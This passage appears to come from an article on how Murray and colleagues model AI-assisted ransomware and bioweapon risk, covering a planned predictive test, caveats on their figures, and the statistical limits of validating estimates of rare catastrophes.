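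The team has not yet checked its estimates against real attacks. It plans to publish advance predictions of the results of experiments that compare people's hacking success with and without AI. One of its ransomware models predicts that attacks which both encrypt and steal data will become much more common once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't happen, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong. But an increase could have causes other than AI, because criminals change their methods from year to year and the police sometimes shut down large groups.

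For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They think the models can help people compare risks and decide where to put defences. Even this needs some care, because an accidentally narrowed range made AI appear to reduce the damage in some cases.

Cybercrime is common enough that a few years of data could expose a wrong model. Rare catastrophes provide much less data to check a model against. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound on that risk. But by the rule for failure-free testing, even 30 years without an attack would only show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability was below about 10%. The illustrative limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a million times lower. Attackers also had no help from capable AI for most of those 30 years.
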